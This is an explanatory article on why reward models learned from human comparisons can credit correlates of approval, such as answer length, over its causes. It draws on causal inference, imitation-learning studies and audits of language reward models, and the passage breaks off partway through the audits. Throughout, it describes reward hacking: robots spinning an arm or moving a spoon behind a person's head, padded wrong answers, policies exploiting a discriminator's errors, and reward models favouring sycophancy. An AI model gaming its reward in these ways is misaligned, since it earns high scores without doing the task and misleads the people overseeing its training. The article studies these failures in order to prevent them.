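# Teaching reward models the causes of human approval instead of its correlates

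## Why can a good predictor of approval reward the wrong behaviour?

A reward model is a machine-learning model trained on human judgements to score behaviour or answers. Developers use one when they cannot write a goal as a formula but people can recognise good behaviour. They then train a second system, the policy, to get high scores. The policy acts or answers, and could be a robot's controller or the language model behind a chatbot. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

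A reward model can predict people's judgements well and still be a bad training target. It may rely on a feature that only accompanies the quality people respond to, and training a policy for high scores then produces the feature without that quality.

### From comparisons to a score

In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2025) divides the training process into three steps. Developers first train a language model that can follow users' questions. They then collect human preferences and fit a reward model to them. Finally, they generate answers with the language model, score them with the reward model, and adjust the language model to make high-scoring answers more likely.

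The preferences usually come from a person who reads two answers to the same prompt and picks the better one. The recorded choice is the person's approval, which can differ from what the person values. In robotics, the two options are trajectories, where each trajectory is the sequence of states and actions in one run of the robot. A trajectory's score is the sum of its steps' scores.

To turn choices into scores, most developers use a formula that Bradley and Terry published in 1952:

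P(y₁ beats y₀ | x) = σ( r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₀) ), with σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here x is the prompt, y₁ and y₀ are the two answers, and r(x, y) is the score of answer y to prompt x. The logistic function σ maps any number to one between 0 and 1. Equal scores give each answer a 50% chance of winning, and a lead of 2 gives the higher-scoring answer an 88% chance. The lead is the log-odds of winning, which is the natural logarithm of the ratio of the chance of a win to the chance of a loss.

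Nobody observes r directly. Developers therefore take a neural network with adjustable parameters θ, let it compute r, and choose the θ that minimises the loss

Loss(θ) = − Σ log σ( r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻) )

where y⁺ is the answer that won a comparison, y⁻ the one that lost, and Σ adds up all comparisons in the data. A network that puts the winner 2 points ahead pays a loss of about 0.13 on that comparison. One that puts the winner 2 points behind pays 2.13. Only differences in score enter the formula, so, as Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025), in *Preference Learning for AI Alignment*, point out, adding any amount that depends on the prompt alone changes nothing.

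The next step is to optimise the policy. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) describes a version in which training maximises the average score minus a penalty, β times the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the new policy and the starting one. The divergence measures how far the new policy's distribution of answers has moved from the starting policy's, and β sets the strength of the penalty. Developers include the penalty because the reward model learned from the starting policy's answers and may be wrong about others.

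### Causes, correlates and interventions

Suppose that a writer who takes more trouble over an answer is more likely to get it right and also writes more, and that the judges care only about whether it is right. A causal diagram of this has three arrows:

effort → correctness → approval

effort → length

An arrow means that changing the item at its tail, with everything else held fixed, would change the item at its head. Correctness is therefore a cause of approval, because changing only an answer's correctness would change how often people approve of it. Length has no arrow to approval, but long answers still win more often because effort makes answers both longer and more correct. Length is therefore a spurious feature, or correlate, which predicts approval in the data without causing it. Effort is the confounder, meaning that it influences both the feature and approval and so makes them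 go together.

Confounders can also come from the judges themselves. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar give the example of medical experts, who ask niche questions, get answers full of jargon, and happen to like that level of detail. A reward model trained on their choices pooled with everyone else's may overgeneralize the experts' preferences to lay readers.

Statisticians distinguish observing a feature from setting it, which they call an intervention. *Causal Machine Learning* (Kaddour, Lynch et al., 2022) explains the difference with a farmer's sprinkler, an example from the computer scientist Judea Pearl. The season affects both how long the sprinkler runs and how much it rains, and both sprinkler and rain make the pavement slippery. A farmer who notices that the sprinkler ran for ten minutes can infer something about the season, and therefore about the rain and the pavement. The farmer learns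 nothing about the season by setting the sprinkler to ten minutes, because the season then no longer affects how long it runs. The probability of slipperiness s is written p(s | d) when the duration d is observed, and p(s | do(d)) when someone sets it.

A counterfactual question goes further than an interventional one because it is about a case that has already happened. *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning* (Bareinboim, Zhang and Lee, 2026) illustrates the difference with a car. "If I brake hard, will I avoid the accident?" is interventional, while "was it the hard braking that prevented the accident?" is counterfactual. For answer length, the observational question is how often long answers win. The interventional question is how often answers would win if someone lengthened them and changed nothing else. The counterfactual question is whether a particular winning answer would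 still have won if it had been shorter.

The comparisons in an ordinary preference dataset give direct evidence only about the observational question of which features accompany approval. Policy optimisation changes the answers, so it depends on the interventional question of how changing a feature would affect approval.

A causal diagram should show what affects the reward model's score separately from what affects human approval. *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026) draws both the causal and the spurious factors of an answer as inputs to the predicted reward. It attributes reward hacking, which is earning high scores without the intended behaviour, to the influence of the spurious factors. For example, an answer's length may raise its score without affecting people's approval.

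### Three reward models that fit equally well

A small example makes the difficulty exact. Let C be 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and let L be 1 for a long answer and 0 for a short one. The reward model has two adjustable weights:

score = a·C + b·L

Every comparison in the data pairs a correct, long answer with a wrong, short one, and the correct answer wins 88% of the time. Its score is higher by a + b. The log-odds of an 88% win rate are ln(0.88/0.12), or about 2, so the loss is smallest when a + b is about 2.

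The weights (2, 0), which credit correctness alone, satisfy this. So do (1, 1), which split the credit, and (0, 2), which credit length alone. All three predict the same 88% for every comparison in the data, so they have the same loss. But a long, wrong answer scores 0 under the correctness-only weights, 1 under the split weights and 2 under the length-only weights, where it ties with the best answer in the dataset.

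More data of the same kind cannot break the tie. For n comparisons the loss is

n · [ −0.88 log σ(a + b) − 0.12 log σ(−(a + b)) ]

and the weights enter only through their sum. Ten times as many comparisons would pin down the sum about three times as precisely, and would leave the division between a and b exactly as open as before. Even (5, −3), a model that punishes length, would fit. Only a comparison in which the two features come apart can tell these models apart.

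Gradient descent, the standard training procedure, repeatedly adjusts the weights in the direction that lowers the loss. Here it moves a and b by equal amounts, so from a start at (0, 0) it stops at (1, 1). If the network instead encodes length three times as strongly, with L running from 0 to 3, gradient descent stops at a = 0.2 and b = 0.6, and length supplies 1.8 of the 2 points. The judges are the same in both cases, so the difference comes from how the network represents answers. This gives some reason to worry about features that are easy to read off a text.

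When the correlation between two features is less than perfect, enough data would in principle separate them, but the model can learn the difference only from the few comparisons that break the pattern. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar tested this with UltraFeedback, a dataset whose answers are rated for truthfulness and instruction-following. They generated choices from a known reward, one quarter truthfulness and three quarters instruction-following, and hid the ratings from the reward model. When the ratings were uncorrelated in training, the model correctly predicted 69.3% of new choices like those in training and 64.5% of choices from a test set where the ratings were negatively correlated. With a training correlation of 0.9, the figures were 67.6% and 57.8%. Accuracy therefore fell by 1.7 points on familiar data and 6.7 points on the shifted data. Both features were real causes of the choices,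 so the experiment shows a model crediting the wrong cause, not a feature that merely correlates with approval. There was also a gap of 4.8 points between the two test sets without any training correlation. In the full UltraFeedback dataset, the two ratings have a correlation of 0.63.

*Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) attributes reward confusion to preference data too limited to separate the true reward function from wrong alternatives. *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* (2026) reports that ordinary methods improved only marginally between 200 and 2,000 preference queries before plateauing, and attributes this to the extra samples reinforcing the methods' reliance on spurious features.

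### What optimisation does to the tie

The choice among (2, 0), (1, 1) and (0, 2) can matter because optimisation changes which answers the reward model has to rank. If those answers always resembled its training data, the choice would be harmless.

Suppose that, on a hard prompt unlike those in the data, the starting policy gives a short wrong answer 97% of the time, a long wrong one 2% and a long correct one 1%. The best policy under the penalised objective above multiplies each answer's starting probability by e^(score/β), then rescales the probabilities to sum to one. With β = 0.5, the three reward models lead to very different policies.

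| Weights (a, b) | Short, wrong | Long, wrong | Long, correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting policy | 97% | 2% | 1% |
| (2, 0) | 63% | 1% | 36% |
| (1, 1) | 58% | 9% | 33% |
| (0, 2) | 37% | 42% | 21% |

Under the length-only weights, long wrong answers start out rare but become the most common output. Correct answers also rise, from 1% to 21%, because on this prompt a long answer is more likely to be right than a short one. But long wrong and long correct answers have equal scores, so their ratio stays at two to one however small β becomes, and correct answers can never exceed a third of the output. The split weights seem tolerable as long as the policy sometimes produces the correct answer. If it never did, these weights would also favour padding, because a long wrong answer still scores one point more than a short one.

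Developers usually check a reward model by measuring its accuracy on held-out comparisons, which they set aside from the dataset before training. This check would not reveal any of these problems, because the held-out comparisons come from the same source as the training data. In the example, all three models pick the right winner 88% of the time, and no model could do better. Developers can use held-out accuracy to detect a model that has failed to learn its dataset, but not to tell which of several equally accurate models will stay accurate once the policy produces something different. In *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, Tien, He and colleagues (2022) found that, in simulated robots, reward models with 93% to 98% test accuracy produced policies that did badly at the real task.

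Ackermann and colleagues give a general argument for why the guide fails. Let θ° be the parameters that best fit human choices between the starting policy's answers, given unlimited data, and let θ* be those that best fit choices between the current policy's answers. θ° can predict choices between the current policy's answers no better than θ* can, and it typically matches θ* only before the first update. Their argument concerns networks that cannot reproduce human judgement exactly and so must make some errors. The two-feature example is worse in one respect, because a perfect model, (2, 0), is available but the data give no reason to choose it.

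The proposed fix reweights the old comparisons, giving more weight to those whose two answers the current policy has become more likely to give. This corrects for changes in how often the policy gives each kind of answer, but only if the data include all of those kinds. If the data contain no long wrong answers, for example, there are no comparisons involving them to reweight.

### Causal Goodhart

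Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) gave an early general statement of the problem in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*. Goodhart's law is the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish several ways this happens. In one, which they call causal Goodhart, someone intervenes to raise a measure, and the intervention itself breaks the link between the measure and the goal. This can happen when the intervention acts on a shared cause of the two, on an intermediate step between them, or on the measure directly. Their example of the last is a teacher who changes students' grades without teaching them anything. Padding a wrong answer similarly raises its score without making it correct.

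Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, applied the idea to reward models, using length as an example. If informativeness makes answers both longer and better, a reward model may learn to rely on length, and optimising against it then produces longer answers that are no better. They distinguish this from extremal Goodhart, in which a relation that holds over the ordinary range fails at extreme values, as when extra detail helps only up to a point. In their experiments, quality rose and then fell as optimisation continued, and they attributed the fall mainly to extremal Goodhart. So a reward model that fails under optimisation has not necessarily confused a correlate with a cause.

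Manheim and Garrabrant also define causal Goodhart more narrowly than later writers do. They exclude cases where someone overlooks a shared cause but only selects among existing cases. The hard prompt above is selection in this sense, because the optimum only reweights answers that the starting policy could already give, and selecting for length did make correct answers somewhat more likely. Adding three paragraphs to a short wrong answer does not make it more correct. Reinforcement learning on a real language model is probably closer to padding, because a general habit of writing more is easier to learn than the right answer to each question. Majka, Bouaziz and El-Mhamdi have since studied the question formally in *On the strength of goodhart's law*, and conclude that learning without knowing the causal structure can put the proxy in conflict with the goal.

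Researchers have tried three ways of separating the causes of approval from its correlates. The first is to design comparisons as interventions, where the experimenter sets a feature that differs between the two options. The second is to make counterfactual edits, rewriting an answer or altering a trajectory to try to change only one feature. The third is to use several datasets collected under different conditions and keep only the relations to approval that hold in all of them.

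## Do imitators and robots learn correlates?

Researchers first studied this failure in imitation learning, where a policy copies an expert without any reward model. In the simplest method, behavioural cloning, a developer records what an expert observed and did, then trains a network to predict the expert's action from the observation. The network predicts actions instead of preferences, but it can learn to rely on spurious features in the same way.

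### The brake light

*Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) gives the best-known example, in which two hypothetical networks learn to drive from the same recordings. The first sees the windscreen and the dashboard, and the second sees the same images with the dashboard covered. A dashboard light comes on whenever the driver brakes. Braking usually lasts for many frames, so the light is an almost perfect sign that the driver is braking, and the first network learns to brake when the light is on. When this network drives, the light stays off until the network itself brakes, so the network does not brake for a pedestrian. The second network cannot see the light, so it learns to react to the pedestrian and drives well.

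De Haan and colleagues trace such correlates to the previous state and action, which influence everything the learner sees next, including things the expert ignores. Once the learner takes over from the expert, its own actions determine what it sees, and the old correlations can break. A symptom of this problem is that the learner performs worse when it has more information.

They tested this on five standard control tasks: MountainCar, in which a car must rock its way out of a valley, the one-legged robot Hopper, and the Atari games Pong, Enduro and UpNDown. They added the expert's previous action to the input, either as extra numbers or, in the Atari games, as a digit in the corner of the screen. They also trained identical networks on the same demonstrations without the previous action. Both kinds of network predicted held-out demonstrations almost perfectly. In Pong, the network given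 the previous action had the lower held-out loss but scored fewer points when it played. Across the tasks, networks given the previous action either needed many more demonstrations to do equally well or failed completely.

In these tasks, the experimenters planted the correlate themselves. For a more natural case, they reproduce results from *Monocular Plan View Networks for Autonomous Driving* by Wang, Devin and colleagues (2019), who trained driving policies in the game Grand Theft Auto V. Only one of the two policies received the car's recent path as input.

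| | With history | Without history |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity on held-out demonstrations (lower is better) | 0.834 | 0.989 |
| Distance (higher is better) | 144.92 | 268.95 |
| Interventions | 2.94 | 1.30 |
| Collisions | 6.49 | 3.38 |

The policy with history predicted the expert better but drove worse on every measure. A plausible explanation is that it copied earlier actions, since a car's recent path reveals how the driver was steering and braking. But the comparison does not show which part of the history the network used. The results also varied a lot, with a standard deviation of 5.72 around the 6.49 collisions.

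### Searching for the features that matter

A standard algorithm for finding the expert's reasons from recordings alone checks whether a feature still carries information about the expert's action once the previous state and action are known. De Haan and colleagues tried this test on MountainCar. The two features the expert used carried 0.377 and 0.707 bits of information about the action, and the planted correlate carried 0.654. Given the previous state and action, these figures fell to 0.013, 0.019 and 0.027, so the algorithm would conclude that none of the three was a cause. The test fails because the car moves deterministically, so the previous state and action already determine the current state, which then adds no information about the expert's action.

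They therefore turned to interventions. Their method works as follows:

1. Describe each hypothesis about the expert by a mask G, a list with one binary entry per input feature. An entry of 1 means that the feature influences the expert, and 0 means that it does not. With n features there are 2ⁿ masks.
2. Train one network on all the masks together. For each training example, draw a mask at random, set the features it excludes to zero, and give the network both the masked features and the mask itself. In symbols, the policy for mask G is π_G(X) = f([X ⊙ G, G]), where X is the observation and ⊙ multiplies entry by entry.
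3. Search for the mask whose policy works best, either by running policies or by asking the expert.

Hopper has 14 input features and so 16,384 masks, and the 30 features used for Pong allow about a billion. Testing them one by one is impractical. The search instead fits a simple model of an episode's total reward:

predicted reward = w₁G₁ + w₂G₂ + … + wₙGₙ + b

After each episode, the algorithm refits the weights and draws a new mask with probability proportional to e^(w·G), so features that seem to help appear more often. At the end, it keeps the features with positive weights. The method is fast because it estimates n weights instead of 2ⁿ scores, but it assumes each feature's contribution is independent of the others.

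The version with expert queries runs a mixture of the policies and picks the states where they disagree most. In the driving example, one such state would have a pedestrian in the road and the brake light off. The expert says what to do in these states, and the algorithm scores each mask by how well its policy matches the expert's answers.

By running policies, the search found the correct mask within tens of episodes on MountainCar and Hopper. Generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL), which trains a policy until its trajectories resemble the expert's, needed about 1,500 episodes to do as well on Hopper. GAIL's learning curves were much the same with and without the planted correlate, so it seems to avoid the confusion. This makes sense because GAIL compares the expert's trajectories with the learner's own.

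Querying the expert also helped on MountainCar and Hopper, and took far fewer queries than DAgger, a method that repeatedly asks the expert what to do in states the learner has reached. DAgger needed hundreds of queries on MountainCar and tens of thousands on Hopper to reach similar rewards. On the Atari games, however, expert queries did not work, while running policies matched the uncorrupted baseline on Pong and UpNDown. De Haan and colleagues suggest that agreement with the expert is an imperfect proxy for reward. This result is awkward for reward modelling because running policies requires the true total reward of each episode, which developers who train a reward model do not have.

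The search also needs disentangled features, meaning that each input number describes one thing. A mask cannot remove the brake light if every number mixes the light with the pedestrian. For the games, de Haan and colleagues trained a separate network to compress each screen into a few dozen roughly independent numbers, and this compression itself lowered performance somewhat. To measure how much disentanglement matters, they applied a random rotation to MountainCar's three inputs, making each new input a blend of the old ones. The rotation lowered the reward from −137 to −145 after 30 episodes of running policies, and from −140 to −165 after 20 expert queries.

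### Is there a confounder?

De Haan and colleagues call the previous state and action a confounder, but Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues (2021) dispute this in *Feedback in Imitation Learning*. States and actions are confounded if the expert acts differently on reaching a state than they would if someone placed them in it. In the experiments above, the learner sees everything the expert reacted to, so there is no confounding. With unlimited demonstrations covering every combination of features, and a network able to represent the expert's policy, behavioural cloning would learn to ignore the previous action.

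On this view, the failure comes from covariate shift, in which the inputs change but the right response to each input does not. The learner relies on the previous action because it predicts the next one well, so one mistaken decision to brake becomes an input that favours braking again. A learner that errs with probability ε per step will make about Tε errors in T steps if errors do not lead to further errors. If each error can lead the learner into unfamiliar states, the bound rises to T²ε. With 100 steps and an error rate of one in a thousand, the expected number of errors is about 0.1 in the first case and at most 10 in the second.

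Spencer and colleagues also regard the benchmarks as too easy to reproduce the compounding errors that engineers see in self-driving cars. Given 25 expert trajectories, plain behavioural cloning came close to the expert on most of seven common control tasks. On Hopper, for example, it scored 3,258 against the expert's 3,554. They also report reasonable results when they used stronger optimisation and different networks to repeat experiments in which others, including de Haan and colleagues, had found cloning weak.

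A hidden confounder can still arise in other data. Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2022), two of whom also worked on the earlier critique, agree with it about de Haan's examples. Their paper, *Causal Imitation Learning under Temporally Correlated Noise*, studies cases where something unrecorded affects the expert's actions for several steps, such as persistent wind when a pilot is trying to fly a quadcopter in a straight line.

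A simple version shows why more data would not help. Let s be the distance from the line, and suppose that the pilot corrects half of it at each step:

s_t = s_(t−1) + a_(t−1)

a_t = −½ s_t + u_t + u_(t−1)

Here a is the recorded movement and the u's are independent gusts with variance 1, each lasting two steps. The gust u_(t−1) pushes the quadcopter to one side before step t and keeps pushing it the same way during that step, so the recordings make the pilot's corrections look weaker than they are. It follows from the covariances that behavioural cloning converges on a correction of one quarter instead of the pilot's one half, and learning from more flights would not fix this. In the same wind, the variance of the learner's distance from the line is 8, compared with 4 for the pilot.

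The proposed solution, from econometrics, is to use an instrumental variable, which affects the input but is unrelated to the hidden confounder. The previous position s_(t−1) qualifies, because the gust u_(t−1) came too late to affect it. Dividing the covariance of s_(t−1) with a_t by its covariance with s_t gives −1.5/3 = −½, the pilot's real policy. In a big dataset, a large gap between this estimate and the cloned one suggests a hidden confounder.

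Swamy and colleagues developed two algorithms for the general, nonlinear case. DoubIL clones the expert, uses a simulator to redraw each state from the one before it, and trains a new policy to predict the recorded action from the redrawn state, which no longer shares its noise with the action. ResiduIL needs no simulator and trains the policy against an adversary trained to predict the policy's errors from the previous state. Both beat behavioural cloning on three simulated tasks with artificial noise. When a disturbance lasts longer, the instrument must be an earlier state, which is less informative about the current one. *Causal Imitation Learning under Expert-Observable and Expert-Unobservable Confounding* (2025) extends the analysis to hidden factors that only the expert can see.

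The diagnosis matters because each one calls for a different cure.

| Situation | Cure |
|---|---|
| The network could represent the expert's policy but has too few demonstrations | More demonstrations |
| The network cannot represent the policy exactly, but the expert sometimes visits every state the learner will reach | A simulator to find where the learner goes, then reweighting the demonstrations to match |
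| The network cannot represent the policy exactly, and the expert never visits some of those states | Asking the expert about states the learner reaches |
| A hidden factor affects both recorded states and recorded actions | Earlier states as instruments |

Reward models can face the same situations. The medical experts described earlier are a hidden factor if nobody records who made each choice. The length example is closer to a lack of coverage.

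More recent work on robots supports the emphasis on coverage. *BPP* (Sobol Mark, Liang and colleagues, 2026) studied tasks that require a robot to remember what has happened. In one simulated task, the robot must enter a seven-digit code, so it has to know how many buttons it has pressed. To help, the researchers also trained the network to predict that number. The predictions improved on expert recordings, but on the policy's own runs their accuracy fell from 86% to 18%, and the success rate fell from 56% to 19%. The number of buttons pressed is a true cause of the right action, but training the network to predict it was not enough, because the network learned to infer it from signs that held only in expert histories.

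Training the policy to predict longer sequences of future actions reduced its reliance on such signs but did not eliminate it. Sobol Mark and colleagues also used a vision-language model to select a few key moments from the history, such as each button press, and hid most of the rest. Many different histories then look alike to the policy, so the demonstrations cover more of the situations it will encounter. On real robots, the success rate was 70% higher than that of the best alternative.

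Visual correlates also remain a problem. *Fidelity-Aware Data Composition for Robust Robot Generalization* (2025) gives the example of a robot that picks up an object always shown against the same background. If the background's texture is easier to learn than the object's shape, the policy may rely on the texture even when the shape is the better predictor. According to *What Matters, When?* (2026), even large pretrained robot policies are sensitive to irrelevant parts of an image.

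### Using the starting state and the expert's gaze

The search over masks requires querying an expert or measuring reward. *Initial State Interventions for Deconfounded Imitation Learning* (Pfrommer, Bai and colleagues, 2023) presents a method that requires neither. The method starts the expert's demonstrations from many random states. It then masks a feature if no part of the starting state is statistically related both to that feature at the first step and to the expert's next few actions.

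The first step is useful because nothing precedes it. At later steps, a display of the previous action correlates with almost everything, since both depend on what came before. At the first step, the display is unrelated to the starting state, which the experimenter chose at random. With unlimited demonstrations and under its assumptions, the method never masks a feature that the expert uses, though it may leave some correlates in place.

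Pfrommer and colleagues tested it on a simulated pole-balancing task and a simulated robot arm, with the previous action displayed in a corner of the image. The resulting policies clearly beat ordinary cloning. In pole balancing, they performed nearly as well as policies trained with the display covered by hand. With the arm, they still fell short of that benchmark, probably because the features were imperfectly disentangled. Experimenters must also be able to set and measure the starting state, which is easier with a simulated pole than with a car in traffic.

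Another approach needs nothing from the expert beyond demonstrations recorded with an eye tracker. In *GABRIL* (2025), Banayeeanzade, Bahrani and colleagues record where people look while they play or drive, then penalise the network during training when its activity is concentrated elsewhere in the image. The trained policy needs no gaze data. Across 15 Atari games with the previous action shown on screen, GABRIL improved on behavioural cloning by an average of 27.1%, compared with 12.8% for the best comparable penalty. GABRIL's average improvement in the original games was 13.0%. In a driving simulator, it gained about 8% on both familiar and new routes.

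Gaze suggests what influenced the expert, but nobody has varied the features to check. People sometimes look at things that do not matter, and they can react to things at the edge of their vision. The method also selects regions of a single image, so it does not address the copying of past actions over time, as Banayeeanzade and colleagues acknowledge. Other researchers use invariant risk minimisation to look for relations that hold across several sets of demonstrations.

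### Rewards learned from comparisons

Tien and colleagues asked whether the same confusion affects reward models. They used three main simulated tasks. In Reacher, an arm must touch a target; in Feeding, a robot must bring food to a person's mouth; and in Itch Scratching, a robot must scratch a spot on a person's arm. Each task came with a known reward function, which they treated as the true reward.

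They first trained an expert policy on the true reward. To get behaviour of varying quality, they made this policy act at random for 0%, 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% or 100% of its steps, and recorded 324 trajectories. They paired every trajectory with every other, which gave 52,326 comparisons, and used the true reward to pick each winner. They then fitted a reward model to these choices with the Bradley–Terry formula and trained a new policy on it for a million steps. Finally, they compared this policy with one trained on the true reward.

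| | Reacher | Feeding | Itch Scratching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model's test accuracy | 0.966 | 0.976 | 0.928 |
| Success of policy trained on the reward model | 10% | 60% | 1% |
| Success of policy trained on the true reward | 83% | 99% | 97% |
| Reward model's score for its own policy | 45.0 | 277.2 | 16.6 |
| Reward model's score for the true-reward policy | 3.4 | 124.0 | 10.3 |

The last two rows show that the reward model scored the bad policy above the good one in every task. Training had therefore followed the learned reward, which rules out the explanation that reinforcement learning failed to find good behaviour. More comparisons helped in Feeding, where success rose from 6% with 780 comparisons to 44% with 7,140 and 60% with the full set. In Itch Scratching, success never exceeded about 1%.

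An exception was HalfCheetah, a running task whose true reward depends almost entirely on forward speed. In that task, the reward model trained on the full set correctly scored the good policy higher. The policy trained on it still did badly, but Tien and colleagues attribute this to reinforcement learning.

The Feeding robot learned to move the spoon past the mouth and behind the person's head. If d is the spoon's signed distance from the mouth along a line through it, positive in front and negative behind, the true reward is roughly −|d|. Nearly all training trajectories approached from the front, where −|d| and −d are equal. The reward model learned something like −d, which keeps rising as the spoon passes the mouth. When the spoon is 10 centimetres behind the mouth, −|d| is −10 but −d is +10.

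The spoon's position is a cause of approval in this task. The reward model learned the right feature but the wrong effect outside the range of the data, which is closer to extremal than to causal Goodhart. A method that only sorts features into causes and correlates would miss this error. Comparisons that included a spoon behind the head could have exposed it.

**Distractors.** Reacher is a clearer case of a spurious feature. The true reward depends on the distance to the target and the effort of the motors, but the reward model's input also included joint angles and speeds. In the training data, faster rotation went with slightly higher reward, and the model gave speed a small positive weight. The policy folded the arm and spun it. The small weight was enough to cause this because spinning drove the speed far beyond its usual range. When the researchers removed such distractors from the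 input, performance improved drastically, and it fell almost in proportion to the number they left in. In Feeding, removing them did not help, as expected from the signed-distance error.

This remedy requires someone to know which features are irrelevant. In Itch Scratching, the reward model had the opposite problem, because it never learned to recognise the combination of contact, movement and force that success depended on. Adding one feature that recorded whether the robot had scratched the spot greatly improved the policy, but larger networks and more data did not.

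In another Feeding experiment, the researchers hid information about the food from the reward model. The resulting policy brought the spoon to the mouth but spilled its contents, and succeeded in only 4.0% of attempts, compared with 97.3% when the reward model had information about all the causes. A policy trained on the true reward succeeded in 99.0% of attempts, also without information about the food. The policy therefore didn't need this information to do the task, but the reward model needed it to judge the attempts. The 97.3% is well above the 60% in the main experiment, so results on this task vary considerably with the set-up.

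**Noisy labels.** Tien and colleagues next simulated less reliable judges. One chose between trajectories with Bradley–Terry probabilities, and so mislabelled fewer than 3% of pairs. Others gave too little weight to early steps, skipped pairs in which both trajectories were poor, or made a random mistake 10% of the time. Policies became much worse, although the reward models' test accuracy stayed high. For the probabilistic judge and the one who skipped pairs, accuracy was at least as high as with perfect labels. Some reward models with 99.5% validation accuracy led to worse behaviour than models with 98.5% accuracy trained on less data.

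### Why the usual checks and penalties failed

When the true reward is known, developers can also compare a learned reward with it directly. EPIC measures the distance between two reward functions over a chosen set of states and actions. Tien and colleagues used it in Feeding to evaluate reward models trained on the probabilistic judge's labels and on perfect labels.

| Distance from the true reward (lower is better) | Probabilistic judge | Perfect labels |
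|---|---|---|
| On behaviour from reward-model training | 0.136 | 0.165 |
| On behaviour from policy training | 0.164 | 0.130 |

The model trained on noisy labels looked better on the data available beforehand but worse on the behaviour that optimisation produced. Similarly, a larger network was closer to the true reward than a smaller one on the training data (0.210 against 0.233) but further from it during policy training (0.707 against 0.598). EPIC did identify the model with hidden causes in advance, at 0.684 against 0.165 for the model that saw everything. EPIC can therefore reveal a large omission before policy training, but a small difference between two models may favour the worse one.

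Penalising the policy for straying from the reward model's training data made performance worse at the strengths Tien and colleagues tried. They trained a discriminator, a network that distinguishes behaviour in that data from behaviour that arose during policy training. They used its output to estimate the KL divergence between the two and subtracted a multiple of the estimate from the reward. The discriminator was also a learned model, and it stayed fixed while the policy changed, so the policy could exploit its errors as well as the reward model's.

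KL penalties may still be useful for language models, where developers can compute the penalty without a discriminator, from the probabilities that the old and new policies assign to an answer. This makes the penalty harder to exploit, but it does not correct what the reward model rewards.

New comparisons should address the problem more directly, since they cover the states the policy has reached. In a preliminary test, the researchers repeatedly sampled ten trajectories from the current policy, compared them with each other and with the old ones, and retrained both the reward model and the policy. After 50 rounds, the reward model still had very low test error and the policy still performed poorly. The researchers used whatever trajectories the policy produced, whereas active query methods try to choose pairs that separate one explanation of the labels from another.

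Simulated judges made all the trajectory comparisons in these experiments. Because the reward functions were known, researchers could identify exactly which features mattered and show that a reward model can go wrong even when its judge is perfectly consistent. But the simulated judges erred only in simple, prescribed ways. Human judges may also be influenced by features that a developer wants the reward model to ignore, in which case those features cause approval.

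## Do language reward models reward surface features?

Researchers can't check a language reward model against a true reward function, as they could in the robot experiments. They instead compare its scores with people's choices, known correct answers, or the choices of another language model.

Length was the first surface feature to attract much attention. Singhal, Goyal and colleagues (2023), in *A Long Way to Go*, found that length correlates with people's choices in preference datasets. They also found that a reward based on surface features alone could work nearly as well in training as a learned reward model. People often call this "length bias", but the phrase can mean any of three things:

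1. Longer answers win more comparisons in the training data.
2. Lengthening an answer raises the reward model's score.
3. Lengthening an answer makes people more likely to approve of it.

The claim that longer answers win describes the preference data, while the claims that lengthening an answer raises its reward score or human approval describe the effects of changing the answer. If longer answers win in the data and lengthening raises the score but not approval, the reward model has learned a spurious feature. If lengthening does raise approval, the reward model is predicting approval correctly, and the remaining question is whether people value what they approve of.

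### How an audit with controlled pairs works

An audit with controlled pairs tests the effects on score and approval separately:

1. Take a prompt and an answer to it.
2. Ask a language model to rewrite the answer so that it has more of one feature, such as length, and is otherwise the same.
3. Score both versions with the reward model and record which gets the higher score.
4. Show the same two versions to people and record which they choose.

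For each pair i, let mᵢ be 1 if the reward model gives the modified version the higher score and 0 otherwise. Let hᵢ be 1 if most people prefer the modified version and 0 otherwise. With N pairs, two measures summarise the results:

skew = (1/N) Σ mᵢ

miscalibration = (1/N) Σ |mᵢ − hᵢ|

Skew is how often the reward model favours the modified version, and people's skew is the same average over hᵢ. Miscalibration is how often the reward model and the majority disagree. A reward model can match people's skew and still be badly miscalibrated. For example, if both favour the longer version in half of the pairs, they could agree on every pair or on none. If their choices were unrelated, they would disagree on about half of the pairs.

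### Five features judged by people

Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) ran this audit in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* on five features common in text from language models: length, structure (the use of lists), jargon, sycophancy (agreeing with the user too readily) and vagueness. In one of their examples of added jargon, a plain sentence about blood pressure and body weight becomes one about "hemodynamic homeostasis" and "adipocyte lipolysis".

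They used 100 prompts for each feature. For length, structure and jargon, the prompts were real questions from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare chatbots. For sycophancy, they generated prompts in which the user states an opinion. For vagueness, they used questions about language-processing research, where a vague answer is clearly worse. The language model GPT-4o wrote and edited the answers. Both versions in each pair were rewrites, which helps cancel out changes that the rewriting itself introduces.

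Three people judged each pair, and the majority decided. The judges were crowd workers in the United States and the United Kingdom, except for the vagueness pairs, which three of the researchers judged because the questions needed expertise. The researchers then tested four open reward models with 2 to 27 billion parameters, all trained on the Skywork preference dataset.

On average, the reward models scored the modified version higher in just over 60% of pairs and disagreed with the majority in 39.4%. Both rates varied widely between features.

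| Feature | Reward models favoured the modified version | People favoured it |
|---|---|---|
| Structure | 89.5% | About as often |
| Vagueness | About 61% | Much less often |
| Length | 60.1% | 33.7% |
| Jargon | 47.5% | 20.9% |
| Sycophancy | Slightly less often than people | About 50% |

Reward models and people both favoured lists, and they disagreed on only 12.6% of pairs. Adding a list therefore caused approval in this experiment, so structure was not a spurious feature here. For length, the reward models usually favoured the longer version, while people usually favoured the shorter one. People disliked jargon, but the reward models were almost neutral about it. They disagreed with people on more than half of the jargon pairs, although about 49% disagreement would be expected if the two sets of choices were unrelated, given how often each favoured the jargon version.

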